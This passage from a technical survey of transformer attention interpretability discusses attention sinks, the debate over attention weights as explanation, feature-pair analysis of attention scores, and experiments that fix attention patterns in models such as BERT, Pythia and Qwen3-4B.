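A head's attention to a sink can depend on the rest of the text. The category head in GPT-2's second layer attends to the start marker when the text contains no other member of the category, and induction heads attend to the first token when there is no earlier copy of the current token. In both cases, a large weight on the sink means that there was no match.

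Later layers could use a head's output as a signal of whether there was a match. Suppose the head gives 0.9 of its weight to a match and 0.1 to the sink, but gives 0.95 to the sink when there is no match. Its output is large in the first case and small in the second, and a feedforward block could respond to the difference. If the sink's value vector is not quite zero, the head also adds nearly the same small vector whenever there is no match, and that vector could itself act as a signal.

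An observer could learn from the weight on the sink that there was no match elsewhere, but this isn't information about the sink token itself. Attention to the sink is therefore still non-referential, since replacing the first word with another would leave that information unchanged, as long as the new word wasn't itself a match.

A trained model still needs its sinks, even though they lack content. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) note in *What are you sinking?* that preventing sinks makes performance collapse, and Llama-2-13B's failure without its first four tokens, described earlier, is an extreme case. Gu and colleagues similarly found a large drop in performance when they removed an extra sink token that a model had been trained with. Without the sink, softmax shifts its weight to ordinary tokens, and heads that were inactive start to copy from them. The models trained with sigmoid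 attention or gates never relied on a sink and predict text about as well as models that do.

Removing only the start marker does less damage. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the loss from 2.66 to 2.79, or about 14% higher perplexity. Only the first two layers lost their sinks, but two other changes could also have contributed to the increase. The model was working without a marker it had always seen in training, and the first real word had to take over as the sink. From the third layer on, the long vector at that position would have obscured most of the word's meaning.

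## The view that attention weights alone cannot show reference

An attention pattern records how much weight a head gives to each token. Sceptics argue that this record can't show whether the attention is referential, because it leaves out what the head copies from a token and whether later layers use the copy. It also leaves out what earlier layers have stored at the token's position, which may be what the head's query matched. Attention sinks show that a head can give a token a large weight and copy almost nothing from it. Sceptics extend the doubt to weights on ordinary words, even when those weights look sensible.

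Someone who holds this view can still believe that early heads are referential, but would want other evidence for it.

### The 2019 dispute over explanation

The argument began with an older kind of text classifier, common at the time, that used a recurrent network followed by a single attention layer. The recurrent network read a text word by word and kept a running summary. Researchers often displayed the attention weights as a heatmap over the words to explain the model's classification.

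Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explained a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They kept each trained model fixed and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01. They usually found very different weights. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times, a confident "negative". Shuffling this review's weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

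A related experiment in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) set the largest attention weight to zero. The model's decision stayed the same in the vast majority of cases.

Changing the attention weights can have little effect on the output when the vectors they combine are similar. If two positions both hold the value 2, the output is 2 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. In a recurrent network, the vector at each word can include information from the whole text, so the vectors have much in common.

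One of Jain and Wallace's comparisons supports this explanation. They ranked words by how strongly the prediction responded to each one, then compared that ranking with the ranking by attention weight. On film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.37 for the recurrent network and about 0.65 for a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer. A transformer's first layer is more like the simpler model, because its heads receive vectors that don't yet include information from neighbouring words.

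In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that the search had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them. It had also chosen new weights separately for each text, which made alternatives easy to find. They instead trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention weights. This also worked, but the weights could not differ from the originals as much as they had in the search.

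Their main experiment then tested whether the alternative weights were as informative as the original ones. They took a simple network that sees each word without its context, and made it combine the words using weights fixed in advance. The table gives its F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
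|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the original weights helped the simple network much more than the alternative weights did, so the original model had learned something about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found tasks where attention was barely needed. On a set of news articles, giving every word equal weight in the recurrent model lowered its score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the weights there could provide little evidence either way.

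"Attention is not not Explanation" concludes that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one describes what the model did. Attention weights can be plausible without being faithful. The paper agrees with the one it answers, "Attention is not Explanation", that very different weights can give the same prediction. Neither paper's experiments used a transformer, and they tested whether the weights affect a prediction, not what determines the weights.

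### Weighting attention by what it moves

A year later, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a correction much like the one Elhage and colleagues later used. It multiplies each weight by the length of the vector that the head moves:

contributionᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ × ‖vⱼ W_O‖

The double bars stand for the length of the vector.

They applied this to BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's heads give very large weights to commas, periods and the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but these tokens contributed little by the corrected measure. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the more attention it received, the shorter its vector tended to be. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

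Common words showed a similar effect. A word's rarity had almost no correlation with its attention weight (0.06) but correlated strongly with the length of its value vector (0.75). BERT thus reduces the influence of words like "the" by giving them shorter value vectors, which an attention pattern doesn't show.

The correction is modest for most pairs of words, because vector lengths within a head typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times their average. A word with 1.5 times the weight of another could still contribute slightly less (1.5 × 0.78 = 1.17, compared with 1.22), but one with twice the weight would usually contribute more.

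In a German–English translation model, the corrected measure matched words to their translations more accurately than earlier work had using the weights alone. In that case, the model represented a relationship between words that the weights had obscured.

The corrected measure still does not show why a head attends to a token. A long vector also does not prove that the token affects the output, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel when the head adds them.

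### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method at Anthropic that addresses the question of why. It starts from features, which sparse autoencoders find in the residual stream. The vector at a position is approximately a sum of features f, each multiplied by its activity a, plus a constant b and an error r:

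xᵢ = aᵢ₁f₁ + aᵢ₂f₂ + … + b + rᵢ

The attention score is bilinear, which means that it is proportional to the query-side vector and also to the key-side vector. One can therefore multiply it out, just as the first section did with GPT-2's token and position vectors:

sᵢⱼ = xᵢ W xⱼᵀ = Σₘ Σₙ aᵢₘ aⱼₙ (fₘ W fₙᵀ) + terms that involve b or r

W is again the QK circuit, and the formula omits the division by √d. Each term in the double sum pairs one feature at the attending position with one at the attended position. The head's weights fix the part in brackets, while the activities depend on the text.

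Suppose that each position has two active features, with these invented numbers:

| Query feature (activity) | Key feature (activity) | Fixed strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt's name expected (3) | Name of an aunt (2) | 1 | 6 |
| Aunt's name expected (3) | Capital letter (4) | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Informal writing (1) | Name of an aunt (2) | 0 | 0 |
| Informal writing (1) | Capital letter (4) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

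The score is 8, and three quarters of it comes from the first pair. The attention pattern would show only that the head attends to the name.

This example is based on a real case, in which a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". Claude Haiku 3.5 continues it with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found that the heads responsible attend more to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted typical names for aunts. They had to remove the feature from 3% to 10% of the model's heads, probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, removing it from fewer than half as many heads was enough.

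The circuit also needs an earlier step that copies "Aunt" to the position of the first "Sally". The head that does this looks like a previous-token head from its attention pattern. But in the feature-pair analysis, its score came mostly from a first-name feature at "Sally" and a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the word before. A pattern that looks positional may therefore depend partly on content. How much this head's score depended on position is unclear, because Kamath and colleagues set position aside in this analysis. In models with rotary encoding, position also enters the scores without passing through the residual stream, so the features there can't fully represent it.

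An attention weight can also have several causes. In a version of the text with "Aunt Mary Sue", the second "Mary" attends to "Sue" both because "Sue" follows an earlier "Mary" and because the two words are part of an aunt's name. Each cause adds to the attention score independently.

The method also helped explain heads that check whether a statement is true. When the model is asked if a banana is yellow, it uses one group of heads whose scores rise when the colour fits the fruit and another whose scores rise when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". This is strong evidence that content determines the weights and that the model uses the result.

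*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives a similar account of a prompt about opposites. A few heads attend to one position because it has features for "large" and "opposite", and they then turn the representation of "large" into one of "small".

Feature pairs explain the attention score for one position, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere.

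### Behaviour spread across heads

Even a full explanation of one head could miss a behaviour that several heads produce together. Suppose one head gives 0.6 of its weight to "dog" and 0.4 to a comma, while another gives 0.4 to the same comma and spreads the rest thinly. If the two heads write opposite vectors for the same token, the comma's contributions cancel and mainly "dog" remains, but neither attention pattern shows this.

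Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for such combinations in an 18-layer transformer. They trained a replacement for an attention layer with 100,000 features, each of which could use any mixture of the layer's attention patterns. They then trained a version that tied each feature to a single head. For the same accuracy, this restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also attended more often between seemingly unrelated words.

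Jermyn and colleagues also found signs that behaviour is spread across layers. A single model of the value vectors in two layers needed about half as many active features as separate models of each layer. They present all of this as preliminary. The improvement in compression is also indirect evidence, since it doesn't identify a particular behaviour that the heads share.

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed case, in a real language model, of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published that October, comes closer. It splits a model's weights into small components that each do a specialised job, and these components usually span several heads. Its examples, mainly from attention layer 1, include attention to the previous token and the movement of information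 from the last syntactic boundary. So even the simplest positional behaviour may not belong to a single head. But sharing a behaviour across heads would not by itself meet Luger and colleagues' condition, because each head's part could still be interpretable on its own.

### Why "Ivory" attends to "a"

The clearest example of a misleading pattern comes from a head that Luger and colleagues examined with HeadVis in the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5. The tokens that give and receive the most attention in this head are mainly place names. But in one text, "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", gave 0.87 of its attention to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", which looks like noise if judged by the tokens.

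Luger and colleagues also wrote 185 simpler sentences that listed five cities and stated that all of them were in one country, when one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The head's weights produce this pattern. Before the head acts, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head turns the vectors into a query and keys, the similarity is −0.47 for the country's own cities and close to zero for cities elsewhere, so the country's own cities get lower scores.

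The text with "Ivory" was about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast was the only other country it mentioned. Splitting the score into feature pairs showed that the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a". The word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia, so an earlier layer must have put the feature there. Luger and colleagues found the head responsible, which attends from "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and writes the Zambia features at "a".

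They checked this account by replacing "Ivory Coast" with other places:

| Place in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

An attention pattern that looks meaningless from its tokens can thus still be referential because of the features it responds to. The head attends to "a" at least partly because of what is represented at that position, and the visible word is irrelevant to that. Classifying this head by its tokens would mistake selection by content for noise.

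The evidence is incomplete because the swaps changed the attending word, whereas the selection test changes the attended position. A stricter experiment would remove the Zambia features from "a" and check whether the attention falls. The account also doesn't explain why Ivory Coast attends so much more than most other countries. Luger and colleagues measured only attention in these swaps, so the case gives little evidence about whether later layers use what the head copies.

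### How far the problem reaches into early layers

This problem can't arise in the first layer of a rotary model, where an attention score depends only on the two tokens and the distance between them.

From the second layer on, the input at a position can include information about earlier tokens. GPT-2's first-layer contextual heads average over recent text, so in a text about Zambia, the position of "a" could hold a trace of the topic after one layer. But a running average is much coarser than a feature for one country, and by later layers there have been more chances for specific information to move between positions. The token at a position should therefore be a better guide to what is represented there in early layers than in middle ones.

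Luger and colleagues found token patterns harder to read in middle layers. One middle-layer head was known for choosing the answer in multiple-choice questions, but its strongest examples on ordinary text included no such questions, and its patterns gave only a vague idea of what it did. Feature pairs suggested that the head more generally finds content the model has marked as relevant and copies it.

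For GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, Elhelo and Geva's automatic method could describe 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. This seems to count against the view that early heads are the easiest to read, because a method for describing heads should do best on the easiest ones.

The two studies look at different halves of a head, however. HeadVis shows where a head attends on real text. Elhelo and Geva don't run the model to describe a head, and they ignore the attention pattern. They use the OV circuit to calculate, for every token in the vocabulary, which next tokens the head would make more likely if it attended there:

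M = E (W_V W_O) U

E contains the embeddings, and U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into predictions. For each head, the researchers took the 30 tokens that the OV circuit amplifies most, listed the five tokens each one promotes, and asked GPT-4o whether the list had a pattern. A head that turns "France" into "Paris" and "Egypt" into "Cairo" is easy to describe this way.

An early head often writes information for the next few layers, not for the final prediction. For example, a head might record at the position of "ability" that the previous token was "interpret". This is useful and easy to see in the head's attention pattern. But the vector the head writes need not make any sensible next token more likely, so the method could find nothing to describe. Elhelo and Geva give much the same explanation for their low coverage of early layers, and add that the method misses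 positional features.

The results therefore don't conflict. A third study helps to confirm this because it examines what heads write without translating it into next-token predictions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), whose survey of GPT-2 small's 144 heads was described earlier, also inspected 30 randomly chosen features from each layer's attention output in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They could interpret 97%, 87% and 97% of the features in the first three layers, compared with an average of 76% in the other nine. In the first layer, only about three features were active at a time, and these recovered 99% of the performance the model loses without that layer's attention output.

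These samples are small, and people judged what counted as interpretable. HeadVis reports an impression from browsing one model's heads, without a count. Still, both suggest that early attention is relatively easy to understand if one doesn't expect it to look like a prediction. The low coverage remains a problem for applying the transmission test to a whole model from its weights, because the method can't describe what many early heads carry.

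### Selective patterns and causal importance

A readable pattern may also belong to a head that a task doesn't depend on. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this on four tasks in three models of about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. For each task, Xu picked heads that attend selectively to the position the task seems to require, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers.

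The results for Pythia 1B show how much the outcome can vary. The name task is to continue a sentence like "When Anna and Maria went to the park, Anna gave a book to". In the year task, the model has to complete a year later than one already mentioned. The city task states where two people live and then asks about one of them. The changes are in percentage points of accuracy:

| Task | Five heads removed | Change | Change with random heads |
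|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Attend to the correct name | +7 | +3 |
| Name | Attend to the repeated name | −33 | −4 |
| Year | Attend to the earlier year | −69 | 0 |
| City | Attend to the correct city | +37 | −8 |

The selective heads were essential in the year task, but removing them in the city task raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of these five heads attend mainly to the first token, and they gave the wrong city almost as much attention as the right one.

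On the name task, removing the heads that attend to the correct answer, and so seem to point at it, did not hurt performance. Removing the model's previous-token heads, which just attend one place back, lowered accuracy by 82 points.

Ablation can also mislead. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that when two components do the same job, removing either one may change little, making both look unimportant. Xu's results contain a likely example. Removing both groups of heads together in the name task lowered accuracy by 53 points, 20 more than removing only the heads that attend to the repeated name, and the model then preferred the wrong name. The heads that attend to the correct name therefore seem to contribute, but other heads can make up for their removal.

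All the heads in the table are beyond the first quarter of the model. In the first layer, the comparison with random heads is less informative. One of Xu's tasks was to continue a sequence such as the days of the week. In OLMo 1B, the five most selective heads for this task were all in the first layer, and removing them cut accuracy by 81 points. But removing five random first-layer heads cut it by 58 points on average, with wide variation between draws. The model needs much of what its first layer does, whatever the task, so a large drop in accuracy is weak evidence about a particular head's pattern.

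Removing a first-layer head removes both its attention pattern and all the token information it copies. The resulting damage could come from losing that information, even if the head's choice of tokens made no difference. To separate these two effects, a researcher has to change the attention weights and leave the value vectors unchanged.

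## What happens when attention weights are fixed in advance

A head that selects tokens purely by position gives almost the same weights on every text, so its average pattern should work about as well as the weights it computes. Researchers have tested this by giving heads one fixed pattern for all texts while taking the value vectors from each text.

If a model performs much worse when its attention weights are fixed in advance, its heads were probably using the content of the text to set those weights. A small drop in performance is harder to interpret, because other parts of the model may compensate.

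### Averaging the patterns of finished models

Early experiments of this kind were on translation. In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) fixed seven of the eight heads in each layer of the encoder, the part of a translation model that reads the source sentence. Each fixed head had a pattern chosen by hand, such as always attending to the previous token or the next one. Only the eighth head learned its own weights. Fixed patterns like these can replace learned heads in translation with little loss.

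Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced attention weights with fixed averages in already trained models. They studied two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which all read text in both directions. For each head, they averaged the weight between each pair of positions across a task's training texts. They used these averages in place of the head's own weights, left the rest of the model unchanged, and trained a small classifier on the model's internal vectors.

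With every head fixed, scores on six tasks fell by 8% on average and by no more than 20%. Fixing half the heads made little difference in almost all cases, and some scores even improved. The results for the smaller RoBERTa model, where the maximum score is 1, show how much the loss depends on the task:

| Task | Original weights | Average patterns | Attention output set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
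| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Judging grammar | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The heads with fixed, average patterns still provided most of the benefit that attention brings to finding names. They did worst at judging whether a sentence is grammatical, presumably because the words that have to agree are in different places in different sentences.

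The better a model's original score, the larger the share of it the model lost when its attention weights were fixed. DeBERTa had the best original scores and BERT the worst. Hassid and colleagues suggest that stronger models make more use of weights that depend on the text. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only six models, and the three designs also differ in other ways.

The 8% figure may understate how much these models use content. The researchers trained the classifier after fixing the weights, so it could adapt to the change. They also moved the marker that ends the input to the same position in every text. About 40% of the average patterns put most of their weight on the opening or closing marker, and fixed weights could not have followed the closing marker if its position had varied between texts.

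The models' performance fell more on predicting hidden words, the task they were originally trained on. The logarithm of perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.7 to 4.5. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to specialisation, because the rise was only 0.44 for ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task. But ELECTRA was much worse at predicting hidden words to begin with, so its performance also had less room to fall.

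### Fixing heads halfway through training

Li and colleagues fixed the attention weights of heads in models that predict the next token, then continued training. They did this to reduce the compute needed for training, since a head with fixed weights needs no queries or keys. Their main model has 124 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 heads each. They trained it on 2.46 billion tokens of educational web text, in passages of 4,096 tokens.

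Halfway through training, they measured every head's attention pattern on 32 texts and calculated the variance score described earlier. They fixed the attention weights of the 36 heads with the lowest scores, a quarter of the total, and resumed training. Training still updated these heads' value and output matrices.

The score follows from the choice of the average as the fixed pattern. For any fixed pattern P, the average squared error against a head's real patterns is:

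error(P) = error(Ā) + ‖P − Ā‖² / T²

Ā is the head's average pattern and T is the number of tokens. The last term is zero only if the fixed pattern P equals Ā, so the average has the smallest error of any fixed pattern. The variance score estimates the error that remains. Suppose a weight is 0.2 in one text and 0.6 in another. A fixed weight of 0.4, the average, is off by 0.2 in both texts, so the average squared error is 0.04. A fixed weight of 0.5 is off by 0.3 and 0.1, which raises the average squared error to 0.05.

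A full pattern for 4,096 tokens has more than eight million weights. Li and colleagues compress it into two lists of 4,096 numbers each:

P(i, j) = exp(α(j) + ρ(i − j)) / Z(i)

Here α(j) is a preference for position j, ρ(i − j) is a preference for a distance, and Z(i) makes the row sum to one. Suppose ρ is 1 for the current token, 2 for the previous one and 0 for the one before that, and α is zero everywhere. The third token of a text then attends to the first, second and third tokens with weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Raising α to 3 at the first position changes these weights to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The distance term can represent a previous-token head, and the position term can represent an attention sink. This formula resembles the positional factor in GPT-2's first layer, but Li and colleagues fit that factor to average weights, which also include typical effects of content.

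The table shows how much higher perplexity was at the end of training than in a model with ordinary attention:

| Model | Passage length | Quarter of heads fixed | Half of heads fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 4,096 | 0.77% | 2.49% |
| 124 million parameters | 8,192 | 0.58% | 2.06% |
| 124 million parameters | 16,384 | 0.45% | 1.79% |
| 1 billion parameters | 8,192 | 0.51% | 2.03% |

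Fixing twice as many heads lowers performance at least three times as much, so the heads with higher variance are harder to replace. The results for the larger model come from a single training run per setting.

### Removing heads or choosing them at random

In a separate set of runs with the smaller model, Li and colleagues compared their method with two alternatives. One removed the same low-variance heads entirely. The other used average patterns but chose the heads at random, with the same number in each layer. Perplexity rose by these amounts:

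| Change to the model | Quarter of heads | Half of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Average patterns, low-variance heads | 0.66% | 2.50% |
| Low-variance heads removed | 0.81% | 3.03% |
| Average patterns, random heads | 1.28% | 3.63% |

When a quarter of the heads were fixed, choosing them at random instead of by variance score nearly doubled the performance drop, so fixing low-variance heads does less harm than fixing others in the same layers. But removing the low-variance heads lowered performance by only 0.14 percentage points more than fixing them did. The drop from fixing them was therefore small mostly because the model depended little on these heads once it had time to adapt, and only slightly because an average pattern is a good substitute for their weights.

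Li and colleagues also tried patterns with random preferences for positions and distances. With a quarter of the heads fixed, these patterns raised perplexity by less than 0.8%, compared with 0.66% for the heads' own average patterns. If the heads had an important function that depended on a particular positional pattern, random patterns should have raised perplexity much more.

### How much a finished model depends on its weights

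Continued training offsets most of the initial damage. When Li and colleagues fixed a quarter of the heads halfway through training, perplexity at first rose by about 5.1%, but the difference had shrunk to 0.67% by the end. When they waited until after training, so that the model could not adapt, perplexity rose by 8.2%.

The smaller figure measures how well a model can learn to do without these heads' own attention weights, while the larger one, 8.2%, is closer to how much a finished model uses them. Even the heads whose patterns vary least therefore contributed something that their average patterns could not replace. The 8.2% may overstate this contribution because later layers receive vectors unlike those they received in training.

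The initial rise in perplexity from fixing heads is a poor guide to the rise at the end of training. Li and colleagues also fixed the 36 heads whose replacement changed the residual stream least. Perplexity rose by 4.1% at first, less than when they fixed the low-variance heads. At the end of training it was 0.79% higher, a larger increase than with the low-variance heads.

In Qwen3-4B, a trained model with 1,152 heads, fixing 10% of the heads without further training lowered accuracy on five tasks by an average of 0.37 percentage points. The average loss was 1.79 points with 20% of the heads fixed and 4.79 points with 30%. The largest loss was on yes-or-no questions about a passage, where accuracy fell from 84.5% to 73.1% with 30% of the heads fixed. Accuracy on such tasks is a coarse measure, since a model can become less certain of an answer and still choose it.

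### Fixing whole layers from the start

In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) trained models with fixed attention from the start. In one version, the queries and keys come from the same random vectors for every text, while the values come from the text itself. The model can still learn which positions to weight more heavily, but it can't change those weights from one text to the next. In the comparison version, a block that processes each position separately replaces attention, so no information moves between positions in those layers.

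The table gives results for models with about 500 million parameters and 24 layers. The LAMBADA task is to predict the last word of a passage, which usually depends on something mentioned well before it. Random guessing would average 39.9% accuracy on the seven other tasks.

| Attention | Perplexity | Accuracy on seven tasks | Accuracy on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary in all layers | 38.1 | 51.9% | 22.9% |
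| Fixed in every second layer | 39.3 | 49.8% | 22.0% |
| None in every second layer | 45.8 | 48.7% | 20.8% |
| Fixed in all layers | 84.8 | 48.0% | 1.3% |
| None in any layer | 993.5 | 40.0% | 0.0% |

Fixed weights are clearly better than no attention because they still let the model move content between positions. A head with fixed weights fails the selection test by design, but the difference between 39.3 and 45.8 is good evidence that it can pass the transmission test.

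The models with fixed weights in all layers could make little use of distant text. When Xue and colleagues increased the available text from 128 to 2,048 tokens, perplexity fell by 45% with ordinary attention but only by 21% with fixed weights.

They also trained a version in which the queries and keys in every layer come directly from the token embeddings. Its attention can depend on which tokens are present but not on their context, as in the first layer of an ordinary rotary model. Its perplexity was 79.9, barely better than with fixed weights, and its accuracy on LAMBADA was 3.3%. Matching tokens by identity alone is therefore not enough for good performance. Much of the benefit of ordinary attention seems to come from queries and keys that already include context, which are available only after the first layer.

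### Random weights and the missing induction heads

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) made the attention patterns random as well as fixed. In their model, MixiT, each position keeps its own vector and adds a random mixture of vectors from the sequence. The mixing weights never change during training, so the model can learn only through its other parts.

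MixiT was compared with an ordinary transformer and with a model whose query and key matrices are random and frozen. The attention weights in this third model still depend on the text, because the random matrices act on vectors computed from it.

| Task | Ordinary | Random fixed weights | Frozen query and key matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking that brackets balance | 95.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
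| Sentiment of reviews | 90.6% | 92.6% | 90.9% |
| Looking up a value by its key | 100% | 11.2% | 97.0% |
| Several lookups in a row | 100% | 48.6% | 96.7% |

The first three tasks don't require a head to find a particular item in an unpredictable place. In the addition task, the digits that belong together are always the same distance apart. Sentiment depends largely on which words a review contains, so a rough mixture of them is enough.

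In the lookup task, the model sees up to 30 key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and must give the matching value. The right pair can be anywhere in the list. Picking a listed value at random would be correct about 13% of the time, so MixiT's 11.2% accuracy suggests that it could not find the right pair at all. The last task repeats this kind of lookup. In the sequence "adcada", the final "a" leads back to the previous "a", which is followed by "d". That "d" leads back to the previous "d", which is followed by "c", so the answer is "c".

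Dong and colleagues trace both failures to the lack of induction heads, which must attend to wherever the earlier copy is. The third model supports this explanation, since it solved the lookup task with one head that attends to the previous token and another, in the next layer, that finds the right value. The third model's query and key matrices were also random, so MixiT must have failed because its attention weights couldn't respond to the text.

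The same difference appears in ordinary language. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity was about 16 for the standard transformer, 22 for the model with frozen matrices and 42 for MixiT.

MixiT's failure does not show that early heads need attention weights that depend on the text. Only the second step of the induction circuit has to find a match in the text. The first step, attending to the previous token, is the same in every text, so a suitable fixed pattern could do it. A model with fixed attention weights in its first layer could therefore still look up values, as long as its later heads computed their weights from the text.

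### What a small average loss can hide

A small rise in perplexity can hide a large decline in a specific ability, because perplexity averages over all tokens and most tokens are predictable without looking anything up. A 0.77% rise in perplexity means the average loss increased by about 0.0077. If the whole increase fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would rise by 0.77, and the probability of the right answer would fall by more than half.

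Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) give a real example of such concentration in *Zoology*, where they compared transformers with gated convolutions, an alternative design that struggles to recall associations from earlier in the text. For instance, if "Tim" appears again after "Tim Rice", the model should predict "Rice". This one skill accounted for 82% of the average difference in quality between the two designs, and the difference was largest for the rarest associations. Fixed attention showed a similar weakness in the experiments by Xue and colleagues, where accuracy on LAMBADA fell almost to zero while the average over seven other tasks fell by only four points.

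Li and colleagues tested recall directly by briefly training models with and without fixed heads to look up values in texts with eight pairs. On texts with 64 pairs, the model with a quarter of its heads fixed was right 54% of the time, compared with 26% for the model with ordinary attention. On longer texts that still had eight pairs, the model with fixed heads did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

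Fixing the low-variance heads therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning to recall, presumably because the other three quarters of the heads can still search the text. But these models had extra training on the task. When Li and colleagues fixed heads in a model that had already learned the task, the advantage was inconsistent. They do not report whether rare recall in ordinary text got worse.

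### Early heads that resist fixed weights

Li and colleagues fixed 36 heads in the 124-million-parameter model, and 21 to 24 of them were in the first four of its 12 layers. This agrees with the low variability that Vig and Belinkov measured in many of GPT-2's early heads. But those four layers have 48 heads, so at least half of the heads there kept their ordinary attention weights.

The fixed heads spread their attention more widely than the other heads in the same layers. At positions in the second half of a 4,096-token text, they put 19% of their attention on the latest 64 tokens, compared with 41% for the other heads. Evenly spread attention would put about 2% there. The fixed heads put only about 0.02% of their attention on the first token, slightly less than an even share, so they were not using it as an attention sink.

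The early heads that are hard to replace are thus the more local ones, but Li and colleagues did not identify what these heads do. Some may be previous-token heads, since concentrated attention tends to raise the variance score. The score measures more than concentration, however. Among the heads they tested one at a time, it still predicted how much replacing a head hurt performance, though less strongly, after they accounted for layer and for how widely the head spreads its attention.

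Duplicate-token heads should be especially hard to replace with a fixed pattern. The earlier copy of a word can be almost anywhere, so an averaged pattern would spread thinly over many positions the large weight that the head normally puts on one token. None of these experiments tested such heads separately.

Replaceable heads may not be concentrated in the early layers of larger models. Of the 115 heads with the lowest variance in Qwen3-4B, 37 were in the first third of the layers, 31 in the middle third and 47 in the last. One possible reason is that many later heads in this model have a strong sink on the first token, and a head that almost always attends there has a stable pattern in any layer.

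In the broadest test of early layers, Xue and colleagues fixed the attention in a block of layers at the bottom, middle or top of a model before training it. Perplexity was about 40 in each case, compared with 38.1 for ordinary attention. They describe the bottom block as the first 6 layers in one place and the first 12 in another, but either includes the whole first quarter of the model. A model can therefore learn to predict text nearly as well without selecting by content in its early layers, provided that its later layers still can.

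Early heads in an ordinary model may still use content. Hassid and colleagues fixed the heads of an already trained RoBERTa model in order, starting from the first layer, and tested how well it could judge whether one sentence follows from another. At every proportion of heads they tried, this hurt performance more than fixing the heads, from any layer, that their method had identified as least dependent on the text. At least some of RoBERTa's early heads were therefore harder to replace than heads elsewhere in the model.

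## How attention changes with depth and training in EleutherAI's Pythia models

Fixing attention weights tests whether a model can work without selecting by content. Researchers can also study how ordinary heads develop by comparing copies of a model saved during training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published such copies of its Pythia models.

### What EleutherAI published

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. It saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so a full run covers about 300 billion.

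Pythia uses rotary position encoding, and its attention and feedforward blocks run in parallel, so both read the same input. The first feedforward block therefore receives only the current token, and the output of the first-layer heads can't be used until the second layer. In GPT-2, the first feedforward block can already use that output.

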